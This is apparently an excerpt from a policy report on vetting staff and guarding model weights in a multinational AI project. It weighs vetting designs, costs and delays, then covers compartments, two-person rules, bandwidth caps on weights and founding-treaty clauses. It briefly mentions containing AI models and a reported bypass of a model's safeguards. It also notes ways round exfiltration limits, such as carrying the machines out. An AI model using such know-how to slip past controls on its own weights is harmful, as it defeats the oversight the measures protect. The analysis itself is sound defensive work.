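The lack of records would affect rechecks most. The American system checks for terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious payments, other crime and credit problems, and also searches public records and information from the person's own agency. An international body would need permanent access to similar databases in every member state, and few governments would grant it. Even the Americans struggle to follow up on their alerts. The number waiting for an investigator rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in a single quarter, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress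 Report* (2026). A small service would do better to interview everyone again each year.

An employer has the legal authority to make consent to vetting a condition of the job and to dismiss anyone who lies, but not to prosecute them. The members could agree by treaty to make lying to the project's investigators a crime in their own courts, much as Germany wanted IAEA members to do for leaks from the agency, but a hostile member would not bring the case.

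### The nearest precedents

No international body runs its own vetting service on the scale of a national one. The European Commission's separate access authorisation comes closest in form, but the Commission bases its decision on a national authority's assessment rather than its own investigation.

The Commission itself investigated after reports that Hungarian intelligence had approached its staff. In May 2026 its spokesman said that, with the investigative tools it had, it had identified no serious security breach and could not attribute responsibility to any individual, according to Agence Europe's *Allegations of internal spying by Hungary* (2026). Little may have happened, but the Commission could not open Hungarian intelligence files and would probably have reached the same conclusion even if a great deal had happened.

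The host-state record checks in NATO's renewal procedure are a partial precedent, but the clearing state has to request them and also evaluates the results. A hostile clearing state could choose not to request the checks, or could ignore the results.

The United Nations screens for misconduct more than for espionage. Its ClearCheck database lists people who left UN organizations over sexual misconduct, so that other UN offices do not hire them. For some posts, the UN also asks candidates and the governments that nominate them to vouch for the candidates' human rights records. ClearCheck does not need national files because its information comes from the UN's own investigations.

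The International Criminal Court has a check that it calls a personnel security clearance. Its vacancy notices mention verifying the applicant's personal history and checking for a criminal record. In 2022 the court accepted an intern who called himself Viktor Muller Ferreira, a Brazilian with a master's degree from Johns Hopkins University. The intelligence service of the Netherlands, the court's host state, identified him as Sergey Cherkasov, a Russian military intelligence officer, and the country refused him entry that April. His degree was genuine, and so were his Brazilian papers, which he had obtained under a false identity. An intern may have faced lighter checks than a permanent employee, but a reference call and a police certificate would not have exposed him.

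European proposals since 2024 have focused more on catching spies than on vetting recruits. In an October 2024 report on Europe's readiness for crises, former Finnish president Sauli Niinistö proposed gradually building EU intelligence structures into a "fully-fledged EU service for intelligence cooperation" that could coordinate some counter-espionage work (Euronews, 2024). He also called for stronger counter-espionage in the EU institutions (Agence Europe). Such a service might have helped with the Hungarian case, but it would still need member states' files to vet a recruit. Euronews describes closer intelligence cooperation alone as controversial because national agencies guard the field tightly. The draft EU regulation on information security would leave vetting investigations with the member states.

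### Design one: a full service that investigates and decides

An invented applicant, Mira, makes the designs easier to compare. She is a 34-year-old engineer from Ruritania, where her parents and brother live. She has worked for six years in the Netherlands, where the joint AI project is based, and applies for a job on the project with access to the model weights. Ruritania is a friendly member when she applies but turns hostile three years after she starts.

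Under the first design, the project's own service sends Mira the same questionnaire it sends applicants of every nationality. Two non-Ruritanian investigators handle her case. One collects police certificates, tax returns, bank statements and employment records from both countries. The other interviews Mira and at least four people who know her, including two she did not name. The service also asks the security services of Ruritania, the Netherlands and any other member with a likely connection whether they know a reason to refuse her. Two adjudicators read the file, and a third decides if they disagree. Mira could appeal to an independent panel. Britain has one, the Security Vetting Appeals Panel, which hears cases after an internal review, according to the Institute for Government's *Government security vetting*.

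When Ruritania turns hostile, its new government can't withdraw Mira's clearance, because Ruritania never issued one, and the project doesn't have to report any worries about her to it. The service can interview her again that week, using her old file. Ruritania was still friendly when it said it knew no reason to refuse her, so its answer is still some evidence for the years it covers.

But if Ruritanian police have since visited her parents, the investigators will probably learn of it only from Mira. She might also have been an informant for Ruritania's intelligence service as a student. A friendly Ruritania would have seen no harm in that and would not have mentioned it to foreigners. The hostile government would inherit her file and might use her as an informant again.

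### Design two: national investigation and a shared file

The second design leaves the investigation with Ruritania. Its national security authority vets Mira to a common standard and sends the project a file instead of a one-page confirmation. The file contains her questionnaire, the results of the record checks, summaries of the interviews and a recommendation. Ruritania may remove informants' names but must mark each cut. A panel employed by the project reads the file, asks questions and decides. After the Fuchs case, the FBI similarly wanted a report on each British scientist rather than a bare assurance.

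The panel would learn about her brother's debts and could judge for itself whether they mattered. The arrangement would also give some protection against a political purge. If the hostile Ruritanian government wrote that it had found adverse information about Mira, at NATO she would lose her access and probably her job. The panel could instead suspend her, ask for the evidence, and restore her access if Ruritania sent nothing convincing.

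Her next full recheck would be harder because Ruritania would be the investigator, and the panel could not rely on anything new in the file. The panel could check the new version against the old one for contradictions, but it would need another state's investigators to find out what had really changed.

Britain splits investigation from decision in a similar way within one government. United Kingdom Security Vetting, the central service, investigates, and some other bodies, such as the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), then decide whether to grant clearance. ONR says in *Developed Vetting (DV) clearance applications* (2024) that it has taken 12 days on average to assess a top-level case after receiving the investigation data.

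The Foreign Office had the same power and used it for Peter Mandelson, Prime Minister Keir Starmer's choice as ambassador to Washington. Its officials granted him clearance against the vetting service's recommendation, a government spokesperson confirmed, according to RTÉ. Olly Robbins, who lost his job as head of the department over the affair, told members of parliament that his security team had been "rigorously independent" despite an atmosphere of pressure (Civil Service World, *Robbins*). The minister Darren Jones then suspended the power of the Foreign Office and a few other organizations to overrule the service, according to Newswav's *‘Unacceptable’ to overrule Mandelson vetting recommendation*.

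Britain was therefore moving away from separate decisions, which a joint project might want to adopt. The situations differ because British departments had no reason to fear that their vetting service worked for a hostile state. Still, the adjudicators on a joint project should not answer to the managers who want the applicant hired.

### Design three: clearance by two states

Under the third design, Mira needs clearances from both Ruritania and the Netherlands, the host state. Each government investigates her under its own law and keeps its own file. The Dutch have access to sources covering six years of her life, including her tax records, landlord and colleagues. They could start a search without a request from Ruritania, which they would need under NATO's renewal procedure.

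If each state catches 40% of agents, the rate used for rechecks in the worked example, one state alone lets through 60% of them. Two states let through 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, provided that an agent who fools one is no more likely to fool the other. If Ruritania deliberately clears its own agents, only the Dutch check can catch them, and 60% get through. The second check also means that more loyal applicants are refused. If each state wrongly refuses 5% of them, together they refuse 1 − 0.95², or almost 10%.

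The members would have to agree in advance on what happens when one of the two states withdraws its clearance. If Mira always needs both clearances, a hostile Ruritania can remove her from the project at any time. If either is enough, Ruritania can keep an agent in place after the Dutch have become suspicious. Under a workable rule, the project would suspend her as soon as either state withdrew its clearance, and a third member would review the case within, say, 60 days. Once the project formally declared that it no longer trusted Ruritania, a third state's clearance would replace the Ruritanian one.

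This arrangement gives the host state a great deal of power. It can block any foreigner, and it collects personal information about everyone at the project, which its own intelligence service might find useful. If the Netherlands turned hostile, the project would lose the second check on all its foreign staff at once. Dutch applicants would also need a second state to check them, and if they had never lived abroad, that state would have little information beyond an interview and the questionnaire.

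The second and third designs would work well together. Ruritania and the Netherlands would both investigate Mira and send their files to the project's panel, which alone could grant or end her access. Neither state could remove her by withdrawing its approval without giving reasons, and the panel could still use Dutch investigators after Ruritania turned hostile. This combination would also help loyal staff. After the Hungarian recruitment story, the former deputy foreign minister István Szent-Iványi said that people now saw Hungarian employees as "potential spies and enemies" (Euronews, 2025). A Hungarian official whom Belgium had also vetted could have answered that suspicion better than one who had only a certificate from Budapest.

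### What it would cost to clear 1,000 people

DCSA's prices for the US fiscal year that began in October 2026 give a starting point. A top-level investigation costs $5,890, or $6,240 with adjudication, so adjudication alone costs $350. Checks abroad add $990. The table assumes that all 1,000 staff need the top level and the checks abroad.

| Design | Cost for each person | Cost for 1,000 people |
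|---|---|---|
| Full service | $6,240 + $990 = $7,230 | $7.23 million |
| Shared file, central decision | $5,890 + $990 + $350 = $7,230 | $7.23 million, including $350,000 for the central decisions |
| Two states, each deciding | 2 × $7,230 = $14,460 | $14.46 million |
| Two investigations, one central decision | 2 × ($5,890 + $990) + $350 = $14,110 | $14.11 million |

Continuous checks with adjudication cost another $7.90 per person per month, or $94,800 a year for 1,000 people. However, DCSA runs those checks on American databases.

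Vetting is cheaper in Britain. Security Cleared Jobs' *How much does security clearance cost in the UK?* gives £2,850 for a first Developed Vetting application in 2024, or £2.85 million for 1,000 people, though this is a recruitment site's figure and not an official price. For the lower Security Check, the Civil Aviation Authority's *CAA Scheme of Charges* (2026) lists £150, or £150,000 for 1,000 people. A project would save a lot by limiting top-level vetting to the people who need it.

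Searching a security service's files looks cheap partly because these prices leave out the cost of running the service, which someone else has paid. The unit costs of vetting that a British minister gave parliament in Hansard (2003) excluded the work of the Security Service, whose costs the Ministry of Defence could not see. Australia's vetting fees also exclude its security service's assessments, according to AGSVA, the country's vetting agency.

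A new service would also lack the scale of a national one. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) allows a rough estimate of the staff it would need. The British service calculated that it needed 1,145 full-time staff in 2022–23, and it had been receiving an average of 17,900 Developed Vetting cases a year. If those staff had done nothing else, each would have handled about 16 cases a year, and 1,000 cases would have taken about 64 person-years. The actual British figure for 1,000 cases must be lower, because the same staff also processed around 165,000 simpler checks a year. International cases, with records in several countries and languages, would take longer.

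Assuming each employee costs $150,000 a year, including office space and travel, the first 1,000 clearances would cost $9.6 million. If 150 new people then join each year and the service fully rechecks a fifth of the staff annually, it would handle 350 cases a year. At the same rate, this would take 22 person-years and cost about $3.4 million a year, bringing the five-year total to roughly $23 million. At DCSA's prices, the first clearances, four years of replacements and five years of continuous checks would cost about $12 million.

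The computer system for vetting could cost as much as the investigators. Britain planned to spend £19 million on a new system, went £9 million over budget and abandoned it in 2021. Even so, cost is a weak argument against independent vetting for a project that would spend billions on chips and data centres.

### How long it would take

Time is a bigger problem. ClearanceJobs reports that a first Top Secret clearance for an American contractor now takes 243 days on average, with 20 days to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. The Performance Accountability Council's report gives 60 days for a top-level investigation, but it counts only the fastest 90% of cases. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, American agencies have often recorded their processing times inaccurately, so neither figure is precise.

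Britain aims to complete 85% of Developed Vetting cases within 95 days. In April 2022 it managed this for only 7%, after demand jumped and the service ran short of staff. It caught up partly by postponing most top-level renewals for a year, which it admitted was a security risk. By November 2025 it was meeting all its targets, the responsible minister said in Parallel Parliament's *United Kingdom Security Vetting* (2025). A small service could easily fall behind in the same way after a sudden intake of recruits, and a member state turning hostile would create a sudden demand for rechecks.

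A project that investigated at the American speed but decided as fast as Britain's nuclear regulator would need 129 days (20 + 97 + 12) per person, so four to eight months is a reasonable expectation. If 1,000 people applied at an even rate over one year and each waited 243 days, about 666 (1,000 × 243 ÷ 365) would be waiting at any time once the queue had built up. The last of them would get an answer about 20 months after hiring began. If each waited 129 days, about 353 would be waiting at any time.

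Two states vetting a recruit at the same time would take as long as the slower one. If they vetted in sequence, an American investigation (243 days) followed by a British one that just met its target (95 days) would take 338 days. About 80% of people going through American vetting start work before it finishes, after a preliminary decision based on partial checks. A joint project could let recruits do the same, as long as they had no access to the weights.

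### Objections to an independent service

#### States will not share their files

Even agencies of a single government have trouble sharing vetting information. In GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2024), 28 of 31 American agencies said their computer systems sometimes lacked the information they needed to accept a clearance from another agency. Those agencies answer to the same president, and the rules generally require them to accept each other's clearance decisions. Intelligence services of different countries have far more reason to withhold information from each other.

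The project's panel could still do a lot with a questionnaire, financial records and interview summaries, none of which needs to reveal an informant. For the most secret material, a state could invite one adjudicator from another member state to its capital to read the original and report only whether the summary was fair. Some governments would refuse even that, and the project could then require a second state to investigate their nationals before giving them access to the weights. Governments that wanted their engineers in those jobs would therefore have a reason to cooperate.

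A state could also agree to share its files and then leave out whatever it liked, and nothing in these designs would stop it. The best protection is to collect the files while relations are good, because a friendly government has less reason to deceive the panel and cannot take the copy back if it later turns hostile.

#### A central file store is a prize for spies

In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management announced that hackers had stolen background investigation records on 21.5 million people. About 19.7 million of them had applied for an investigation, and most of the other 1.8 million were their spouses and partners. The hackers also took 5.6 million people's fingerprints. Many of the records contained the questionnaires in which applicants list their relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and psychological treatment. American officials blamed China, which denied responsibility.

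A foreign intelligence service could use such records to choose targets for blackmail or bribery. It could also compare the records with an American embassy's staff list, where a supposed diplomat with no State Department record might stand out as an intelligence officer. The Washington Post reported that the CIA withdrew several officers from Beijing as a precaution.

Repairing the damage has also been slow. The United States began developing a new vetting system in 2016. In February 2026 it was still incomplete and was due to be finished in the 2027 financial year, according to GAO.

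A joint project's archive would hold files on far fewer people, but they would be the people a thief of model weights wanted to find. Leaving the files in national capitals would not remove the danger, since Herman Simm, who spied for Russia, had Estonia's files in his office. It would also mean that if Ruritania turned hostile, it would hold the only copy of Mira's file.

Because the numbers are small, the project could keep its files on paper in a strongroom with no network connection and make adjudicators read them there. A thousand files of 200 sheets each would fill about 20 metres of shelf. This would be slow and irritating, and a disloyal adjudicator could still photograph a page, but nobody could copy the whole archive remotely. The service could also destroy interview notes after the appeal period and keep only what the next recheck required.

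#### Privacy law stands in the way

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows the processing of criminal records only under official control or under a law that provides safeguards. It also restricts sending personal data to international organizations. Mira's consent would be a doubtful legal basis, because she loses the job if she refuses, and her brother has not consented. National authorities avoid many of these restrictions because national security lies largely outside EU law.

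A treaty could supply the missing authority if each member passed a law to carry it out. The treaty would have to specify which records the service could collect, how long it could keep them and who would hear complaints. Applicants could not expect to see everything. In *The vetting charter* (2025), United Kingdom Security Vetting promises people who fail as full an explanation as possible, but warns that there may be limits on what it can share. An appeals panel that could read the whole file would best make up for this, and many national systems offer less.

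A project founded as an EU body, as the Centre for Future Generations proposed, would have another legal problem, because the EU treaty leaves national security as the sole responsibility of each member state. A government that did not want to hand over its files would cite that clause.

#### The members will fight over who runs it

Whoever ran the service could block other countries' scientists and learn their weaknesses, so every large member would want the job. Members might also argue about the cost. British government departments have to use the central vetting service and pay for its reforms, and some complained to the National Audit Office that they had no say in how it spent the money.

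Fixed rules would reduce disputes among members. The director could come from a small member state and serve a single term. Investigators and adjudicators would not handle a compatriot's case, and each adjudicator on a case would have a different nationality. A budget set for several years would make it harder for a member to withhold money as punishment for an unwelcome decision. If the members controlled the service by vote, a country with a majority of the votes could control everyone's clearances, as the United States could in Forethought's proposed project.

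Even with rules about nationality, someone would have to vet the service's own investigators. At first they would hold national clearances, since no others would exist, so a member state planning ahead could place an agent among them. The founders could have at least two states besides an investigator's own check each of the first investigators, and the service could recheck them within a year, using colleagues of other nationalities. This would be manageable with a staff of about 60, but the founders would have to finish the first checks before the service could clear anyone else.

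## Rules and access limits that reduce reliance on clearances

A joint project could limit the harm any one person can do instead of building a large vetting service. Edward Snowden, a contractor who ran computers for the US National Security Agency, held a top secret clearance in 2013 when he copied thousands of its documents and flew to Hong Kong. General Keith Alexander, who headed the agency, said there had been no red flags, Rappler reported. About 1,000 other administrators had the same kind of access, according to The Washington Times (2013). Alexander then limited what an administrator could do alone. Vetting all the administrators again would have given little assurance, since Snowden had passed his vetting too.

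### Dividing the work

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), explains how an AI company could split its research into compartments, closed groups that see only their own code, papers and results. It describes five levels of security and follows an imaginary researcher, Dr. Chen, through them. She chooses training data and needs to know how a secret training recipe depends on it.

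With no compartments, a colleague answers her question in a minute by pasting the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At the third level, someone on the recipe team writes her a summary that leaves out the techniques, and software logs the transfer. At the fourth, two people must approve the summary, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify her if it leaked. At the fifth, she doesn't know who works on the recipe, and answering her takes at least four people. Her question goes through an administrative office, two researchers write the summary in a sealed building, a security officer reviews it, and she receives it on a removable disk.

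Suppose the 30 people from State X in the invented example work in six compartments, five in each, and each has a 5% chance of being an agent. The chance that X has an agent in a given compartment is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The chance that it has one in all six is about 1 in 7,500. X still has a 79% chance of reaching at least one compartment, but it will probably reach only one or two. If X chooses its recruits deliberately, it needs six of them to reach every compartment, or one research director who has access to all six.

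It is hard to estimate how much compartments slow research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that strict separation is particularly difficult in AI because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. The twenty experts they consulted agreed that compartments were necessary but disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worth the lost productivity. Only one had AI research listed as an area of expertise, so the panel knew more about security than about how the measures would affect researchers' productivity.

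By 2025, OpenAI was walling off code, data and even conversations between teams on important projects such as its o1 model, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Futurism reports that OpenAI called this "information tenting". A leading company can evidently work this way and still release models, though OpenAI's staff all answer to one employer.

The fifth level in the RAND study restricts the most sensitive research to people cleared under a single national system, with no routine access for foreign staff. No joint project could meet this requirement. A project with several member states would have to stop at the fourth level or replace the requirement with a clearance decision of its own.

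### Two people from different states

After Edward Snowden's leaks, the National Security Agency let administrators access or move key information only when a second administrator was present. It also locked its server rooms and required a two-person team to enter them. *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* quotes Keith Alexander, the agency's director, as saying that the change would take time because the agency had some 15,000 sites to fix. The American military had adopted a similar rule after Chelsea Manning, an army private, copied hundreds of thousands of secret files. Daily Dot points out that two people acting together can defeat a two-person rule.

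In May 2025, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced in *Activating ASL-3 protections* that two parties had to authorise access to its model weights. The SL5 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues would also require two authorised people to be present at all times in rooms that hold the most sensitive systems. It suggests enforcing joint approval with cryptography, for example by giving each person part of a key, so that a guard or manager cannot waive the rule.

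For a joint project, the two people should also have different clearing states. Otherwise, two citizens of X could approve each other's theft. If 5% of X's 30 people are agents, independently of one another, the chance that there are at least two is

1 − 0.95³⁰ − 30 × 0.05 × 0.95²⁹ = 45%

Now suppose that 90 people from other states can also approve access to the weights, and that one in a thousand of them is an agent who would help X. The chance of at least one agent among the 90 is 1 − 0.999⁹⁰, or 9%. Under a two-state rule, X needs an agent in each group, and the chance of that is 79% × 9%, or 7%. The ordinary two-person rule reduces the danger from 79% to 45%, and requiring the two people to come from different states reduces it further to 7%.

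X can still deceive the second person. An administrator who doesn't understand the commands her colleague types can at most report what she saw, so both people need the skills for the job. That requirement is the main drawback of the two-person rule, along with having to wait for a partner at night. The project would need enough specialists from each of several states to form pairs even after it had suspended everybody from one of them. It could reduce the burden by applying the rule only to a short list of acts, such as copying weights, changing permissions, replacing disks and switching off logs.

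### Keeping the weights where they are

Model weights are large files, which makes them easier to guard than a training recipe. In 2025 Anthropic began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held its weights. An unusually large flow would raise an alarm, and security systems could block it. The company hoped eventually to set the limits so low that a thief would struggle to get the weights out before anyone noticed.

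Thiergart and colleagues would build the limit physically into the equipment. Their "weight enclave" is a set of machines in a single building, with no connection to outside networks and a hard cap on outgoing data. Suppose a model takes up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A connection of one gigabit per second could transfer it in about four and a half hours. At one megabit per second, it would take 185 days, or 46 days if the thief first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size.

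A limit of one megabit per second allows about 20,000 words of text through each second, which would be plenty for a thousand researchers reading the model's answers but might be far too little for thousands of AI agents running experiments outside the enclave. The SL5 draft suggests sending out only the final results and keeping the model's intermediate reasoning inside. It also bans interactive coding in the enclave. A researcher who wants to try a small change near the weights would have to submit the code to be tested and cryptographically signed, though quick experiments could continue elsewhere.

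Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted disks. According to the draft, this might make it impossible to train one model across distant sites, which a project with data centres in several member states might want to do. The disks are also the obvious way around the cap, so the two-state rule is most important for them.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives some idea of the practical burden of isolation. That summer OpenAI moved its research to more isolated systems, mainly to contain its own AI models rather than to stop spies. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in August a significant number of workloads were still on hold. A project that built in isolation from the start would avoid the disruption of moving, but isolation would still hamper its daily work.

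Companies did not design their early controls for a state that turns hostile after granting clearances. The Anthropic policy behind the 2025 measures put "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" out of scope, according to a passage quoted in the online essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's 2026 policy covers insider threats and recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive. Google DeepMind also added measures against insiders in April 2026, according to the review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. These are companies' promises about their own employees, whom they can dismiss without asking a foreign government.

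### Recording who did what

Snowden's theft led the National Security Agency to start tracking what its administrators did and what they took. According to Blockchain News, Anthropic aims to keep comprehensive records of critical AI development work and have AI search them for insider threats.

Logging slows research less than the other measures, but on its own it mostly helps identify who took the weights after they are gone. To prevent theft, alerts have to stop transfers automatically, and the project has to accept that they will sometimes block legitimate ones.

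In a joint project, the people who read the logs should come from a different state from the people whose activity the logs record. The project should also keep a second copy of the logs in another country, where an administrator under pressure at home cannot alter it. Logs would not show whether a researcher had remembered a method or photographed a screen.

### Clauses for the founding agreement

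These limits give the other members time to respond, but somebody still has to decide when a member's clearances are no longer good enough. Neither NATO nor the EU has a rule for making that decision. The six clauses below are an invented draft of rules that a joint project could adopt.

#### Declaring that a member's clearances no longer suffice

> The other members may make this declaration if they have good reason to doubt that a member's authority clears people honestly. Each has one vote, and two-thirds must agree. The member concerned may speak but not vote. The declaration lapses after six months unless the other members renew it by another two-thirds vote. In an emergency, the security director may put it into force for up to 14 days while they decide.

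NATO had no such clause in 1974, and Portugal apparently left nuclear planning only because its president agreed to. In a project with nine members, eight would vote and six would have to agree, so a hostile member would need the support of three others to block the declaration. If all eight had to agree, as the EU requires before it suspends a member's rights, the support of one would be enough. If only a bare majority had to agree, members would be tempted to use the clause against a scientific rival.

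If the members distrust two governments at once, they should vote on each case separately and let each accused government vote on the other's case. Two hostile members could then protect each other with the help of two more. But if the accused could not vote on each other's cases, a faction could accuse half the members at once, leaving nobody to vote against it.

"Good reason to doubt" is a low standard because the government with the evidence may be unable to share it without exposing an agent. The six-month limit compensates for the low standard. Portugal's allies were worried for less than two years, and a permanent exclusion would have punished the government that replaced the one they feared.

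A large member might refuse to sign an agreement with a clause that removes its vote when its own clearances are in question. In Forethought's proposed project, for example, the United States would hold 52% of the votes but would lose them all in such cases. If the founders exempted the United States, the clause would protect the project only against its weaker members.

#### Suspending people by role

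> From the day of a declaration, people who rely on that member's clearance may not hold the roles on the agreed list. This is not a finding against them. They keep their pay, contracts and other work. Every listed role has a trained deputy cleared by a different state.

If the Baghdad Pact relied on national clearances, Iraqi clearances would have stayed valid for eight months after the 1958 coup. NATO's directive would still leave each agency head to review staff from a hostile member state one at a time, which is slow and makes every removal look like an accusation. An automatic rule agreed in advance would treat every member's citizens alike. It would still be hard on loyal staff, so it should cover only the roles that could expose the weights or the controls around them.

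#### Setting a deadline for individual review

The project's vetting panel must hear each suspended person and decide within 45 days whether they may return. If a case is still open at that deadline, the project must offer the person permanent work at the same grade without access to the weights. Within six months, the panel must also recheck everyone else whom that member cleared.

At 20 rechecks a month, the panel could just meet the deadlines for both the 30 and the 120 people from State X. The clause addresses two failures. NATO can let someone work indefinitely on an expired clearance while a renewal is pending, and the Romanian employee of eu-LISA lost his case partly because he had not asked the right office for a hearing. The clause therefore names the office.

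A missed review deadline must not restore access automatically, or a hostile government could regain access for its agents by obstructing the review. Passing the review should make someone eligible to return but not guarantee it, because reviews miss some agents.

#### Letting another state clear the person

Another member state may clear a suspended person who asks for it, but only if that state can examine at least the last five years of the person's life and prosecute them for a leak. The first state cannot veto the new clearance.

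Purged Turkish officers who won asylum in Germany would still have needed security clearance certificates from the Turkish government to work for NATO again. British officials in Brussels faced a similar but milder problem after Brexit. NATO already lets one member clear another's citizens for work on classified contracts, so a clause allowing the same for staff jobs would extend an existing practice.

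It would not help an engineer who came straight from State X a year ago, because she has no five-year record elsewhere and an investigator could say little about her. She would need other work until she had lived abroad for longer. Even for someone with a long record, a full investigation would probably take four to eight months, so the 45-day review could only produce a first decision.

#### Keeping suspicions from a hostile authority

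> Nobody may send any suspicion, questionnaire or security record about a staff member to an authority under a declaration. If the security director has reason to distrust an authority that is not under a declaration, the director may instead report to another member's service for up to 90 days, with written approval from the chair of the vetting panel.

The second sentence matters more than the first, as the Herman Simm case shows. In 2005 Estonia was a loyal ally and no one would have voted to reject its clearances, but Simm, a Russian agent, ran the office to which NATO would have reported its suspicions. The second sentence would also cover a translator who reported an approach by Hungarian intelligence while Hungary was still a member in good standing.

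Honest governments will resent this clause when they learn the project has investigated one of their citizens without telling them. The 90-day limit and the second signature are meant to keep its use rare. If the director or the chair comes from the state in question, a deputy from another country must decide instead.

#### Protecting people from a political withdrawal

> When a member withdraws a clearance, the person loses access that day but keeps their contract. The member has 30 days to give its reasons to the project's appeals panel. If the member gives none, or the panel finds that it acted because of the person's opinions or origins, another member may clear the person. If the person was only on loan from the first member, the project may then hire them directly.

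Turkey's purge is the main reason for this clause. Its last sentence is necessary because most of the officers belonged to the Turkish armed forces and had no NATO contract to protect. The clause would also have helped the Belgian computer technician, who lost his job less than seven months before he won his appeal.

A hostile government could exploit the clause by pretending to persecute its own agent. It could withdraw the agent's clearance, jail a cousin to make the persecution look real, and wait for a sympathetic member state to grant a new clearance. That state therefore has to investigate the applicant as thoroughly as it would a stranger. The panel also cannot help relatives at home, and a careful government would invent a non-political reason for withdrawing a clearance.

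### What people already know

Suspending someone stops them from learning more, but they keep what they already know. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that valuable AI methods are often compact and easy to transfer, and a person can pass one on in conversation. At their strictest level, they suggest travel restrictions and on-site housing. These measures would make it harder to hire good researchers, and they would not affect a scientist who resigns and goes home to State X.

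Know-how loses value as methods improve. The same study reports that between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, someone who left two years ago knows methods that need eight times as much computing power as current ones. But if X had been far behind to begin with, even those methods could save it years of work. Compartments help most here because they limit what people know before anyone has reason to distrust them, but founders cannot add them after a member state turns hostile.

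### When the host state turns hostile

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter giving the order included no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. To be sure of complying, it shut off both models for all its customers. A US official confirmed the letter to Bloomberg Government.

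The government ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. The law firm Mayer Brown thinks the worry about foreign military intelligence had some basis in the public record, but calls a licence requirement for every foreign person unprecedented.

This order went to an American company, and the United States had not turned against an international project. But it shows how little clearances matter when the host state acts. If a joint project in California had received the same letter, a British engineer with Britain's highest clearance would have lost access that evening, and the other members could not have restored it by a vote.

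The founding agreement could exempt the project from such orders and forbid the host to enter its buildings, much as treaties protect embassies. That would help against a host that still cares about its obligations. But a hostile host could send soldiers, and they could ignore staff limits such as two-person rules and get around a cap on outgoing data by carrying out the machines.

Encryption would protect model weights on a disk if the keys were kept in other countries. But the chips have to hold unencrypted data to run the model, so anyone with physical access could target them. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that detect tampering and can erase what they hold, but these features take years to develop. According to their March 2026 draft, makers of commercial AI chips did not count physical attacks among the threats their security features were meant to resist.

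A second site in another member state would prevent one host from cutting everybody else off from the model, but it would also give a second government the chance to steal it. The founders should therefore use two hosts only if they are more worried about losing the model than about theft. Either way, they should keep usable weights only in countries whose governments they could tolerate having the model, because they may not be able to stop a host from taking it.
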